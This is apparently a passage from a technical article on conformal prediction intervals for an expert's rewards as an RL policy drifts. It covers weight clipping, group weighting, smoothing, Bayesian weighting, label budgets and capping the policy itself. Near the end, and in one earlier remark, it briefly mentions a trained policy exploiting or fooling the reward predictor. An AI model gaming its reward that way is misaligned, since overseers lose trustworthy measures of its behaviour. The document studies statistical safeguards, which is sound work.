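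The same thing happens with the agent whose exploration rate falls from 0.4 to 0.2 over 20 steps. Clipping the ratio at 55 lowers coverage by about 1 point and cuts the number of labels needed for finite intervals from about 1,280 to 580, but with 50 labels, half the new episodes still get infinite intervals. Clipping at 32 lowers coverage by 5 points and raises that share to 72%.

Clipping the weights of whole responses becomes impractical once the policy has drifted far. The earlier extrapolation gave a small language model a drift of about 0.7 nats per response after one update and 7 nats after ten. Under the lognormal approximation, keeping the lost mass to 0.05 after one update requires a clipping limit of about 8, and getting finite intervals for all responses then takes roughly 150 labels. After ten updates, the limit is about 230,000 and the number of labels is over 4 million.

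Estimating the lost mass needs unlabelled episodes too. In the example with B = 5, the clipped weights have a standard deviation of 0.71, so an average over 100 old episodes would be off by about 0.07, which is more than the lost mass. The lost mass also equals the average of max(1 − B/w, 0) over new episodes, so an operator with exact ratios can estimate it from those instead. That quantity has a standard deviation of 0.18 here, so the same accuracy takes about a sixteenth as many episodes.

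### Experiments with clipped weights

The main experiment used iWildCam, a collection of photographs from wildlife cameras. A model assigned each photograph to one of 182 species, and the score was one minus the model's probability for the true species. In each of 30 trials, Wang and Goel calibrated on photographs from 20 camera locations and tested on 20 others, so the cameras and the lighting changed. The coverage target was 80%.

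Unweighted conformal prediction fell well short of the target coverage. Average coverage was close to 80% with ordinary weighting, clipped weighting, and likelihood-ratio regularised quantile regression, a related method that Joshi and colleagues proposed in 2025. Coverage varied least across trials with clipped weighting.

Average coverage stayed near 80% for the smaller limits but fell well below it for B = 40 and B = 80. This is a little puzzling, because coverage also stayed near the target with ordinary weighting, which amounts to a very high limit. One possible explanation is that the fitted ratios were less stable when the limit was high.

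A second experiment gave mixed results. Wang and Goel predicted crime rates in 1,994 American communities, calibrating on those with a low share of a given ethnic group and testing on those with a high share. For shifts in the Hispanic and Asian population, clipping kept coverage near 80% with little variation, while coverage under ordinary weighting varied a lot. For the shift in the Black population, clipping at a low limit left coverage far below the target, and only ordinary weighting and clipping at high limits avoided this shortfall. Wang and Goel suspect that their family of ratios did not fit this shift. The design also breaks the overlap assumption, since every test community had a share above the median and no calibration community did.

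They advise against choosing B by cross-validation, because the least-squares loss is itself very noisy when large weights are possible. Instead, they add a penalty to the loss, proportional to B and to the square root of the number of inputs divided by the sample size. In a simulation with 200 inputs, a single penalty strength worked for every sample size from 50 to 500, although the best B rose with the sample size.

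### Clipping a ratio that is already known

In September 2026, Pournaderi analysed two uses of a limit on the ratio. In the first, the operator leaves the weights alone and only the proof truncates them. If r is the lost mass at B, the probability that coverage falls short of its target by more than γ is at most

exp(−2m(γ − r − κ)²/B²) + r/κ

for m calibration episodes and any κ between 0 and γ − r. This shows that ordinary weighting eventually works even with unbounded ratios. But for the ratio 1/(2√x), even the best choice of B and κ requires more than 3 million labels for 90% confidence that the shortfall is at most 10 points.

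In the second use, the operator clips the weights. Pournaderi raises the target by the total variation distance between the real policy and the one that the clipped weights describe, which is never more than the lost mass. In the hard-episode example with B = 3, the distance is 12.5 points and the lost mass is 20. For 1/(2√x) with B = 5, they are 4.75 and 5. The operator also adds a margin for the particular calibration set. Both the distance and the margin depend only on the ratios, so the operator can choose B before the expert grades anything.

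Rejection sampling can also clip the weights at B by keeping each episode with probability w/B, or always if w is above B. The table compares the methods on two simulated shifts, for 95% coverage with 95% confidence. One is the earlier example of a rare subgroup with a ratio of 21. In the other, a roughly normal input shifts by one standard deviation, and the ratio goes up to 33. Widths are relative to those of weighted intervals without a safety margin.

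| Shift | Labels | Weighted | Weighted, clipped | Rejection sampling | Rejection sampling, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare subgroup | 2,000 | +19% | +14% (B = 5) | +37% | +12% (B = 1) |
| Rare subgroup | 20,000 | +5% | no clipping | +8% | no clipping |
| Normal input | 2,000 | +40% | +38% (B = 16) | +75% | +28% (B = 10) |
| Normal input | 20,000 | +8% | no clipping | +10% | +7% (B = 16) |

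Clipping helps most when labels are scarce, and it helps rejection sampling more than weighting because rejection sampling discards most of the calibration set when a few ratios are large. With 20,000 labels, the variance is small enough that clipping is rarely worth the bias it adds. Clipping gained essentially nothing on a milder shift, where the largest ratios belonged to a large part of the new population. The smallest sets here had 2,000 labels, far more than most experts would provide.

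### The efficient threshold

Pournaderi's efficient threshold (November 2026), a correction for exact ratios, reduces the variance without clipping the weights. If the weights in the calibration set average 1.2 instead of the expected 1, the set probably contains too many high-weight episodes, and dividing by the total weight only partly corrects for this. The method estimates how the weighted share of covered episodes changes with the average weight, then adjusts that share to what it would be if the average were exactly 1.

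For large samples, no regular method that uses the same calibration data and the known ratio has a smaller variance. The saving, in the variance multiplied by the number of labels, is

Cov_target(w, covered)² / Var_behaviour(w),

where "covered" is 1 if the interval contains the reward and 0 otherwise. Suppose, in the hard-episode example, that the threshold misses 20% of the hard episodes and none of the ordinary ones. The covariance is −0.22 and the variance of the ratio is 1.78, so the saving is 0.028. The variance falls from 0.428/n to 0.400/n, and 100 old labels become worth 22.5 fresh ones instead of 21. The gain is larger for some shifts, such as the simulation mentioned earlier in which the variance fell by 20%.

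Clipping or smoothing the weights loses the finite-sample guarantee, which requires each episode's share of the total weight to be the probability that it was the new one. The adjusted shares are no longer those probabilities. An operator with thousands of labels loses little without the guarantee. With 20 labels, the guarantee is the main reason to use conformal prediction, and adjusting the weights can't supply high-weight episodes that the calibration set lacks.

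### Weighting whole groups

When the ratio takes only a few values, a simpler rule achieves the same large-sample variance. Bhattacharyya and Barber (2024), in *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction*, consider data that fall into groups, such as pupils from different schools. The mix of groups changes, but the distribution inside each group does not. If group k makes up a share q_k of the new population and n_k of the calibration examples, each of those examples gets the weight

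q_k / n_k.

If a group has no calibration examples, its whole share q_k goes to an infinite error. The new example gets no infinite error of its own, so all new examples have the same threshold, and the operator doesn't need to know which groups they belong to. The shares q_k come from unlabelled data or from a mix of groups that the operator chooses. Bhattacharyya and Barber prove a coverage guarantee somewhat below 1 − α. In this setting, it is much tighter than Lei and Candès's general bound for estimated ratios. The guarantee can hold even when every group is small, as long as there are many groups.

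With few groups and few labels, the shortfall can be large. Suppose 20 labelled episodes include two hard ones, and hard episodes make up half of the new policy's output. Each of the two gets 25% of the weight, so the 90% threshold is at least the larger of their errors. If hard episodes always have larger errors than ordinary ones, this threshold covers two thirds of new hard episodes on average and 83% of all new episodes. Every interval is finite, whereas the standard method would give hard episodes infinite intervals. About 12% of sets of 20 contain no hard episode, and then every interval is infinite.

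Wang and Goel combine the two ideas by clipping the group ratios at B. When the samples from the two policies are the same size, the fitted ratio for a group is the number of new examples divided by the number of old ones, capped at B. This avoids the main computational problem with their general method, which is that fitting a clipped function can be very hard.

For reward intervals, the groups might be topics or kinds of task. The assumption is then that training changes how often the policy produces episodes from each group but not which episodes it produces within a group. As with feature ratios, a policy that trains against its reward predictor will probably violate this assumption.

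### Smoothing the errors

Kernel smoothing changes the errors rather than the weights. A small calibration set contains only a few distinct errors, and the standard method treats everything beyond the largest as unknown. In March 2026, Hennhöfer and Preisach proposed replacing each error with a smooth bump, such as a narrow normal distribution, whose area is the episode's share of the weight. The p-value of a new error is the total area to its right, which can be arbitrarily small, so the method doesn't need an infinite error.

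To produce an interval, the method would set the half-width at the point where the area to the right is α. In the earlier example with nine episodes, a new episode with weight 1 gets an infinite interval at 90% coverage without smoothing. With normal bumps, the half-width is 0.97 if their standard deviation is 0.1 and 1.06 if it is 0.2. In both cases, the interval ends at a point determined by the bumps' tails rather than by any observed error.

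Hennhöfer and Preisach choose the width of the bumps by leaving out one score at a time and checking how well the rest predict it. They also clip the weights at their 5th and 95th percentiles. They prove that the p-values become valid as the calibration set grows, if the estimated ratios converge to the true ones and the bumps narrow at a suitable rate. They offer no guarantee for the small calibration sets the method is meant for.

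The evidence comes from anomaly detection on nine datasets, with 20 random splits each. The methods had to flag unusual cases while keeping the average share of false alarms among the flagged cases to 10%. On the smallest dataset, with 106 training examples, standard weighted p-values found no anomalies, randomised ones found 10% of them, and smoothed ones found 42%, with false alarms making up about 8% of flagged cases. Across all the datasets, smoothing slightly exceeded the false-alarm limit once.

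These results don't show that smoothed intervals would cover an expert's rewards. The half-width would no longer depend on the new episode's weight, so an episode unlike any the old policy produced would get a finite interval of the same width as a familiar one. The operator would lose the warning that an infinite interval gives.

### Random weights and unlucky calibration sets

In *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, Lou and Luo (2026) address the variation between calibration sets directly. They keep the weights but treat each episode's share as uncertain, and choose a threshold large enough for most of the plausible shares.

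1. For each calibration episode, and once more for the new episode, draw a random number from an exponential distribution with mean 1.
2. Multiply each number by the episode's weight. For the new episode, use the average weight of new episodes. Divide by the total to get random shares.
3. Find the smallest threshold for which the errors above it, including the infinite one, have a total share of at most α.
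4. Repeat this many times, and take the threshold that is large enough in 95% of the draws. If the ordinary weighted quantile is larger, use that instead.

If the ratios are exact, the random shares of the calibration episodes follow from a standard Bayesian model with no assumptions about the shape of the error distribution. Lou and Luo also derive Kish's effective sample size, n_eff, from this model, as the total concentration of the Dirichlet distribution that best matches the random shares.

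Meeting the 95% requirement takes more labels than achieving average coverage. With no drift, an operator needs at least 29 calibration episodes to keep the infinite error's share at or below 10% in 95% of draws. An operator with 20 would get no finite threshold. In a typical set from the hard-episode example, the minimum rises to about 79. Rejection sampling would require about 145 labels for the same confidence, but its guarantee is exact.

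When the ratios are estimated, the 95% describes the model and no longer guarantees how often the method fails. Lou and Luo therefore prove a separate bound, in which the ratio's mean absolute error reduces coverage only in proportion to how much the chance of a miss varies between episodes. If the operator estimates the hard episodes' ratio as 4 when it is actually 5, Lei and Candès's bound allows a loss of 10 points of coverage and this part of the new bound allows about 5, while the actual loss is 3. The new bound also has terms for sampling error and for a change in the grading standard. Estimating the grading term requires new labels.

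The experiments measured how often a calibration set gave a miss rate above 10%, which should happen for at most 5% of sets. All the ratios were estimates. The simulated regression used 200 calibration points and 10,000 trials. The PovertyMap task is to predict wealth in unfamiliar countries from satellite images, and the Fashion-MNIST task is to classify pictures of clothing.

| Method | Simulated regression | PovertyMap | Fashion-MNIST | Interval length in the regression |
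|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, unweighted | 92.3% | 29.0% | 100% | 9.4 |
| Weighted, average guarantee only | 42.8% | 18.7% | 45.0% | 11.0 |
| Weighted Bayesian | 5.0% | 1.6% | 6.5% | 13.4 |

The weighted Bayesian method came close to its 5% limit on failures, with intervals 22% longer than those from ordinary weighting. In the regression, it failed in 6.7% of trials with the exact ratios, so it can slightly exceed the limit even when the weights are right. In another simulation, with ten calibration points, it found no usable threshold in 93% of trials.

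A poor ratio estimate did much more damage. In the Fashion-MNIST test, the shift depended on how uncertain the model was about each image. When Lou and Luo trained the ratio classifier without explicit measures of that uncertainty, its weights were too even. The failure rate rose from 6.5% to 28%, while the effective sample size stayed near 80% of the calibration set.

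## Limiting policy drift and collecting new labels

Clipping and smoothing use the labels the operator already has. The operator can also collect more labels, or keep the new policy close enough to the old one that the existing labels still apply to it.

### A budget for old labels

By the earlier rule of thumb, weighted intervals become wide or infinite when the effective sample size falls below 1/α − 1. Solving for the number of labels gives a budget:

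n ≈ (1/α − 1) × (1 + χ²).

At 90% coverage, the operator needs nine labelled episodes times the mean squared ratio. For the agent whose exploration rate falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the mean squared ratio is 13.9 over 20 steps and 193 over 40, so the operator needs about 125 labelled episodes for 20 steps and 1,740 for 40. At 95% coverage, the operator needs 264 and about 3,670.

These budgets are somewhat low. If the calibration weights add up to their average total, 27% of the new policy's 20-step episodes still get infinite intervals with 125 labels, and 13% of its 40-step episodes do with 1,740 labels. Reducing the 20-step share to 10% takes about 195 labels.

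### Labelling the new policy's episodes

If the expert grades episodes from the target policy, every ratio is 1 and nine labels are enough for a finite 90% interval. A label costs the same whichever policy generated the episode, so grading target-policy episodes is cheaper whenever the old set is more than nine labels short of the number needed. For example, an operator who has 50 old labels and needs 125 could buy 75 more labels for old-policy episodes or nine for target-policy episodes. The exception is a policy that nobody wants to run before knowing its likely rewards, such as a new way of treating patients.

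The advantage of old labels is that a single set can serve every version of the policy during training, while fresh labels go out of date as training continues. A compromise is to label one batch at the start and another when the exploration rate reaches 0.3, so that each batch covers only half of the policy change.

| Episode length | One batch at the start | Two batches | Fresh labels for the final policy only |
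|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 125 | 18 + 20 = 38 | 9 |
| 40 steps | 1,740 | 36 + 45 = 81 | 9 |

Two batches save so much because the mean squared ratio grows roughly exponentially with drift. Under the lognormal approximation, if the variance of the log ratio grows by 0.1 with each update, a batch that has to cover ten versions of the policy needs 9 × exp(0.9), or about 22 labels, or 2.2 per version. Labelling every version separately takes 9 per version. A single batch for 50 versions needs about 1,200 labels, or 24 per version, so relabelling this rarely takes even more labels than relabelling after every update.

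The small language model in the earlier extrapolation drifted much faster, by about 0.7 nats per response at each update. At that speed, the variance of its log ratio grows by 1.4 per update, and the number of labels needed quadruples. Labeling nine fresh responses after every update therefore requires the fewest labels. Covering the tenth update with labels from the initial policy would take about 11 million labels.

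Even without drift, however, nine labels make a poor calibration set because coverage varies widely from set to set, and one set in twenty gives less than 72%. An operator who will rely on one set for a while should probably collect 22 fresh labels, which is enough for 90% coverage with 90% confidence, or 29 for 95% confidence.

### Pooling labels from several policies

After a few rounds of relabelling, the operator has batches from several past policies. One way to combine them is to treat the whole collection as a sample from a mixture of those policies, in which each policy's share is its share of the labels. If batch k makes up a fraction s_k of the labels, an episode's weight is

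w = π_target / (s_1 π_1 + s_2 π_2 + …),

where each π is the probability of the whole episode under that policy.

Every episode's probability under the mixture is at least s_k times its probability under policy k. The pooled weight is therefore at most 1/s_k times the likelihood ratio of the target policy to policy k. This holds for every k, so one batch from a policy close to the target is enough to keep all the weights moderate.

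In the 20-step example, an operator with 50 old labels might add nine from the new policy. The new policy then makes up 9/59 of the mixture, so no weight can exceed 59/9, or about 6.6, compared with a maximum of 142 against the old policy alone. The pooled set has an effective sample size of about 19, which is more than the combined 12.6 from using the nine new labels (9) and the 50 old ones (3.6) separately. The new episodes include kinds that the old policy rarely produced, so the old episodes no longer need huge weights to represent them. One small drawback is that a few intervals from the pooled set can be infinite if the weights add up to less than they do on average, whereas the nine new labels alone always give finite intervals.

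The standard guarantee applies to these weights only if each labelled episode is an independent draw from the mixture. For each label, the operator would therefore pick one of the saved policies at random, run it, and send the result to the expert. Real batches usually have fixed sizes, such as 50 and then nine. Shuffling them gives every position the same distribution, but the draws are still not independent. *Uncertainty Quantification With Multiple Sources* (2024) warns that pooling isn't automatically valid when the sources have different input distributions. It proves that coverage approaches the target in large samples if each data point's source is drawn at random.

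The difference is easy to see with very few labels. Suppose one label comes from a policy that produces 10% hard episodes, and another label and the new episode come from a policy that produces 50%. If exactly one of the three episodes is hard, the probability that it is the new one is 0.225/0.475, or 47%, while the mixture weights give 54%. The gap shrinks as the batches grow, and for two independent batches a computer can calculate the exact probabilities without listing every ordering.

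Pooling also requires that no policy in the collection learned from an earlier batch. Operators usually want later policies to learn from earlier batches, since labels are expensive and retraining on them improves the predictor.

### When the policy has learned from the calibration labels

In a simple example, a predictor gives every story 80 points, and an expert's noisy grades are 80 or 60 with equal probability. The operator labels 100 stories, each on a different topic, and 50 of them get 80. Training on these grades produces a policy that writes only about the 50 topics whose stories got 80. The standard weights are 2 for those stories and 0 for the others. Every error with nonzero weight is zero, so the interval's half-width is zero. But the expert gives half of the new stories 60, so coverage is 50%.

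In this example, the policy moved towards topics whose grades were high by chance, and the weights then concentrated on those grades. The formula of Tibshirani and colleagues assumes a fixed target policy, but here a different draw of grades would have led to a different policy.

Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) call this situation feedback covariate shift in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, an early version of their paper on biomolecular design. The labelled data are independent draws from one distribution. The distribution of the new input can depend on those data but not on their order, and the distribution of the label given the input stays the same. In their motivating example, a biologist measures some proteins, fits a model to the measurements, and uses the model to propose a better protein.

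They correct the weights based on what would have happened if the new episode had swapped places with a labelled one. For a new episode and a candidate reward y, the procedure is as follows.

1. Remove labelled episode i from the data and put the new episode in its place, with reward y.
2. Retrain the policy on the altered data.
3. Divide the retrained policy's probability of episode i by the behaviour policy's. This is the weight of episode i.
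4. Repeat for every labelled episode. The new episode's own weight uses the actual policy.
5. Keep y if its score is no larger than the weighted quantile.

The intervals have the usual coverage guarantee for any number of labels and any way of training the policy, as long as the order of the data doesn't affect training. But they require retraining the policy about 150 times for a single new proof, if there are 50 labelled proofs and three possible marks. For ridge regression and Gaussian processes, the predictions are linear in the candidate reward, so Fannjiang and colleagues need only n + 1 fits for n labels, however many candidate rewards there are. No such shortcut is known for a language model trained by reinforcement learning.

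If replacing one label barely changes the trained policy, the corrected weights are close to the standard ones. Replacing one label may have this little effect when an operator trains on thousands of labels, but probably not when they train on 50.

Fannjiang and colleagues also describe splitting the labels and keeping the calibration part out of training, which is easy to do and restores ordinary covariate shift. If the operator collects new labels every round, splitting need not waste any. Each new batch can be used for calibration first and join the training data only when the next batch has arrived. Once labels have been used for training, they can't return to a pooled calibration set with standard weights, so the operator has to choose whether to reuse old labels for training or for calibration.

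#### Several rounds of feedback

Prinster and colleagues study policies that change every round in response to all the data collected so far. Their general theorem needs the probability of every ordering of the data. Under repeated feedback, the probability of an ordering is the product, over episodes, of the probability that the policy would have produced each episode given the episodes before it. The factors for the expert's grades cancel because the expert grades a given episode the same way in any order.

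If the initial n episodes are independent draws and the order of the training data doesn't matter, t rounds require on the order of (n + 1) × (n + 2) × … × (n + t) terms. Starting from 50 labels, that is 51 terms for one round, 2,652 for two, about 140,000 for three and over 400 million for five. Prinster and colleagues therefore keep only the factors from the last d rounds. This makes the computation manageable for small d, but the weights become approximate and the exact guarantee no longer applies.

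Prinster and colleagues tested the approximation on a protein design task, using a neural network and starting with 32 training points and 32 calibration points. Over ten rounds, coverage stayed at the target with d = 3 or 4, while unweighted intervals and intervals that allowed for only one round of feedback both lost coverage. In active learning, where a model repeatedly chooses the data point it is least certain about, d = 3 kept coverage at the target for 70 steps. Some of the protein intervals were infinite, which Prinster and colleagues take as a sign that the design procedure was moving too aggressively.

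### Capping the policy itself

To remove the infinite intervals, Prinster and colleagues capped how strongly the model could favour any one data point. They set the cap as high as possible while keeping the share of weight on a new point below α, and it rose automatically as labels accumulated. In the active learning experiments, the cap eliminated infinite intervals on all four datasets without reducing coverage. The model's accuracy sometimes improved more slowly at first but ended up about the same on most datasets.

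The same idea works for a policy. Instead of clipping the weights and leaving the policy alone, the operator changes the policy so that large ratios never arise:

π_capped = min(π_target, β × π_behaviour) / ψ.

Here β is the cap and ψ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ratio of the capped policy to the old one is at most β/ψ. This ratio is exact for the policy that runs, so capping the policy doesn't reduce coverage, as clipping only the weights can. The operator can choose β from the ratios of unlabelled episodes, so the calibration labels don't influence the policy and the ordinary guarantee applies.

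In the 20-step exploration example with 50 old labels, intervals are finite for weights up to about 5.6. Setting β to about 3.5 keeps every weight of the capped policy within that limit. A typical set of labels then gives no infinite intervals, compared with 50% for the uncapped policy, and the effective sample size rises from 3.6 to about 14. However, the capped policy changes behaviour less. The old policy averages 7.2 non-greedy actions per episode, the new one 3.6 and the capped one 4.5. If each non-greedy action reduces reward by the same amount, the capped policy keeps about three quarters of the improvement.

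### Letting the labels choose the cap

*Conformal Policy Control* uses the labels to set how far a policy may move. It starts from a safe policy, whose average loss is known to be acceptable, and an untested optimised policy. The loss can be any bounded measure of harm, such as 1 if an output breaks a rule and 0 otherwise. The user sets a limit α on the average loss, and the method searches for the largest β that keeps the average loss within that limit.

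1. Record the loss on each calibration episode. At first these all come from the safe policy.
2. Start with a very small β, for which the capped policy is almost the same as the safe one.
3. Weight each calibration episode by its probability under the capped policy divided by its probability under the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced it.
4. Add an imaginary new episode with the largest possible weight and the worst possible loss.
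5. Compute the weighted average loss. If it is at most α, raise β and go back to step 3. At the first failure, stop and use the last β that passed.
6. Draw an output from the optimised policy and keep it with probability min(1, β × π_safe/π_optimised). If it is rejected, draw another.

When β is small, the method can instead draw outputs from the safe policy and keep each one with probability min(1, π_optimised/(β × π_safe)). This wastes fewer draws.

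The infinite error of a reward interval plays the same role as the imaginary episode in step 4. Starting from the safe end matters because the estimated loss can rise and fall as β grows. An operator who tested every β and took the largest that looked acceptable would tend to pick one whose loss the sample underestimated.

Since the labels choose β, the resulting policy depends on them, and the guarantee has to allow for this. If losses lie between 0 and B, the average loss of the chosen policy is at most

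α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where ε measures stability as the average relative change in β when one calibration episode is swapped for another. With α = 0.1, B = 1 and a cap that typically moves by 10%, the bound is 0.19, almost twice the limit the user asked for. A small calibration set can easily be that unstable. The theorem also assumes exact weights. In practice the method treats past data as independent draws from the mixture of past policies and estimates the largest weight from a sample of outputs, which could miss a larger one.

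#### Fixing the width and limiting the drift

The method controls a loss rather than the width of an interval, but an operator can count it as a loss when an interval misses the true value. The operator fixes the interval's half-width in advance, then uses the method to find how far the policy can move before the interval misses too often.

In the hard-episode example, with the exponential errors assumed earlier, an interval with a half-width of 5 points misses 4% of the old policy's rewards and 19% of the new policy's. At that half-width, the share of hard episodes can rise from 10% to 26% with misses kept at 10%, if labels are unlimited. With 100 labels of typical composition, the share can rise to only 21%, because the imaginary worst-case episode takes up part of the 10% allowed for misses. With 20 labels the limit is 11.5%, so the policy can hardly change. Alternatively, the share can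 rise to 50% if a half-width of 8.1 points is acceptable.

#### What the experiments found

The hardest test in *Conformal Policy Control* was a search for high-scoring sequences of 32 tokens, a synthetic problem modelled on protein design. Some sequences are infeasible, just as some real proteins can't be produced. A language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences and learned from their scores over 20 rounds. Without a cap, the share of infeasible proposals soon rose above 80%. With the cap, the user could control that share through α. Values of α above 0.6, which still allow more than 60% of proposals to be infeasible, gave slightly better results than no cap, probably because the model wasted fewer trials.

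In active learning on three datasets, the method started with 48 labelled points, about ten of them for calibration, and ran for ten steps. It kept rule violations at the 20% limit while prediction error fell, and in some cases the final error was lower than without the limit. In a two-dimensional optimisation problem with a 40% limit, violations stayed well below the limit at all three settings of the baseline's sampling temperature. The baseline alone violated the rule more than 40% of the time, and its rewards were no better.

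These results give some reason to think that capping does little harm, but the uncapped policies were wasting many of their trials on infeasible outputs, so capping had an obvious benefit. It could do more harm to a policy that is learning something useful and new. The loss in each experiment was also a rule that a program could check, and no policy trained against a learned model of an expert's grades.

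For whole texts, the cap would make the sampler reject most responses. Suppose the operator of the language model that has drifted by 7 nats per response has 300 labels from the initial policy. Finite intervals for every response require ratios of at most about 33. Under the lognormal approximation, β is then about 3.8 and the sampler keeps 11% of the trained model's responses, so the model has to write about nine responses for each one it delivers. A kind of response that the initial policy produced once in 10,000 runs could make up at most 0.33% of the output, whether it is a trick that fools the reward predictor or a better way of doing the task.
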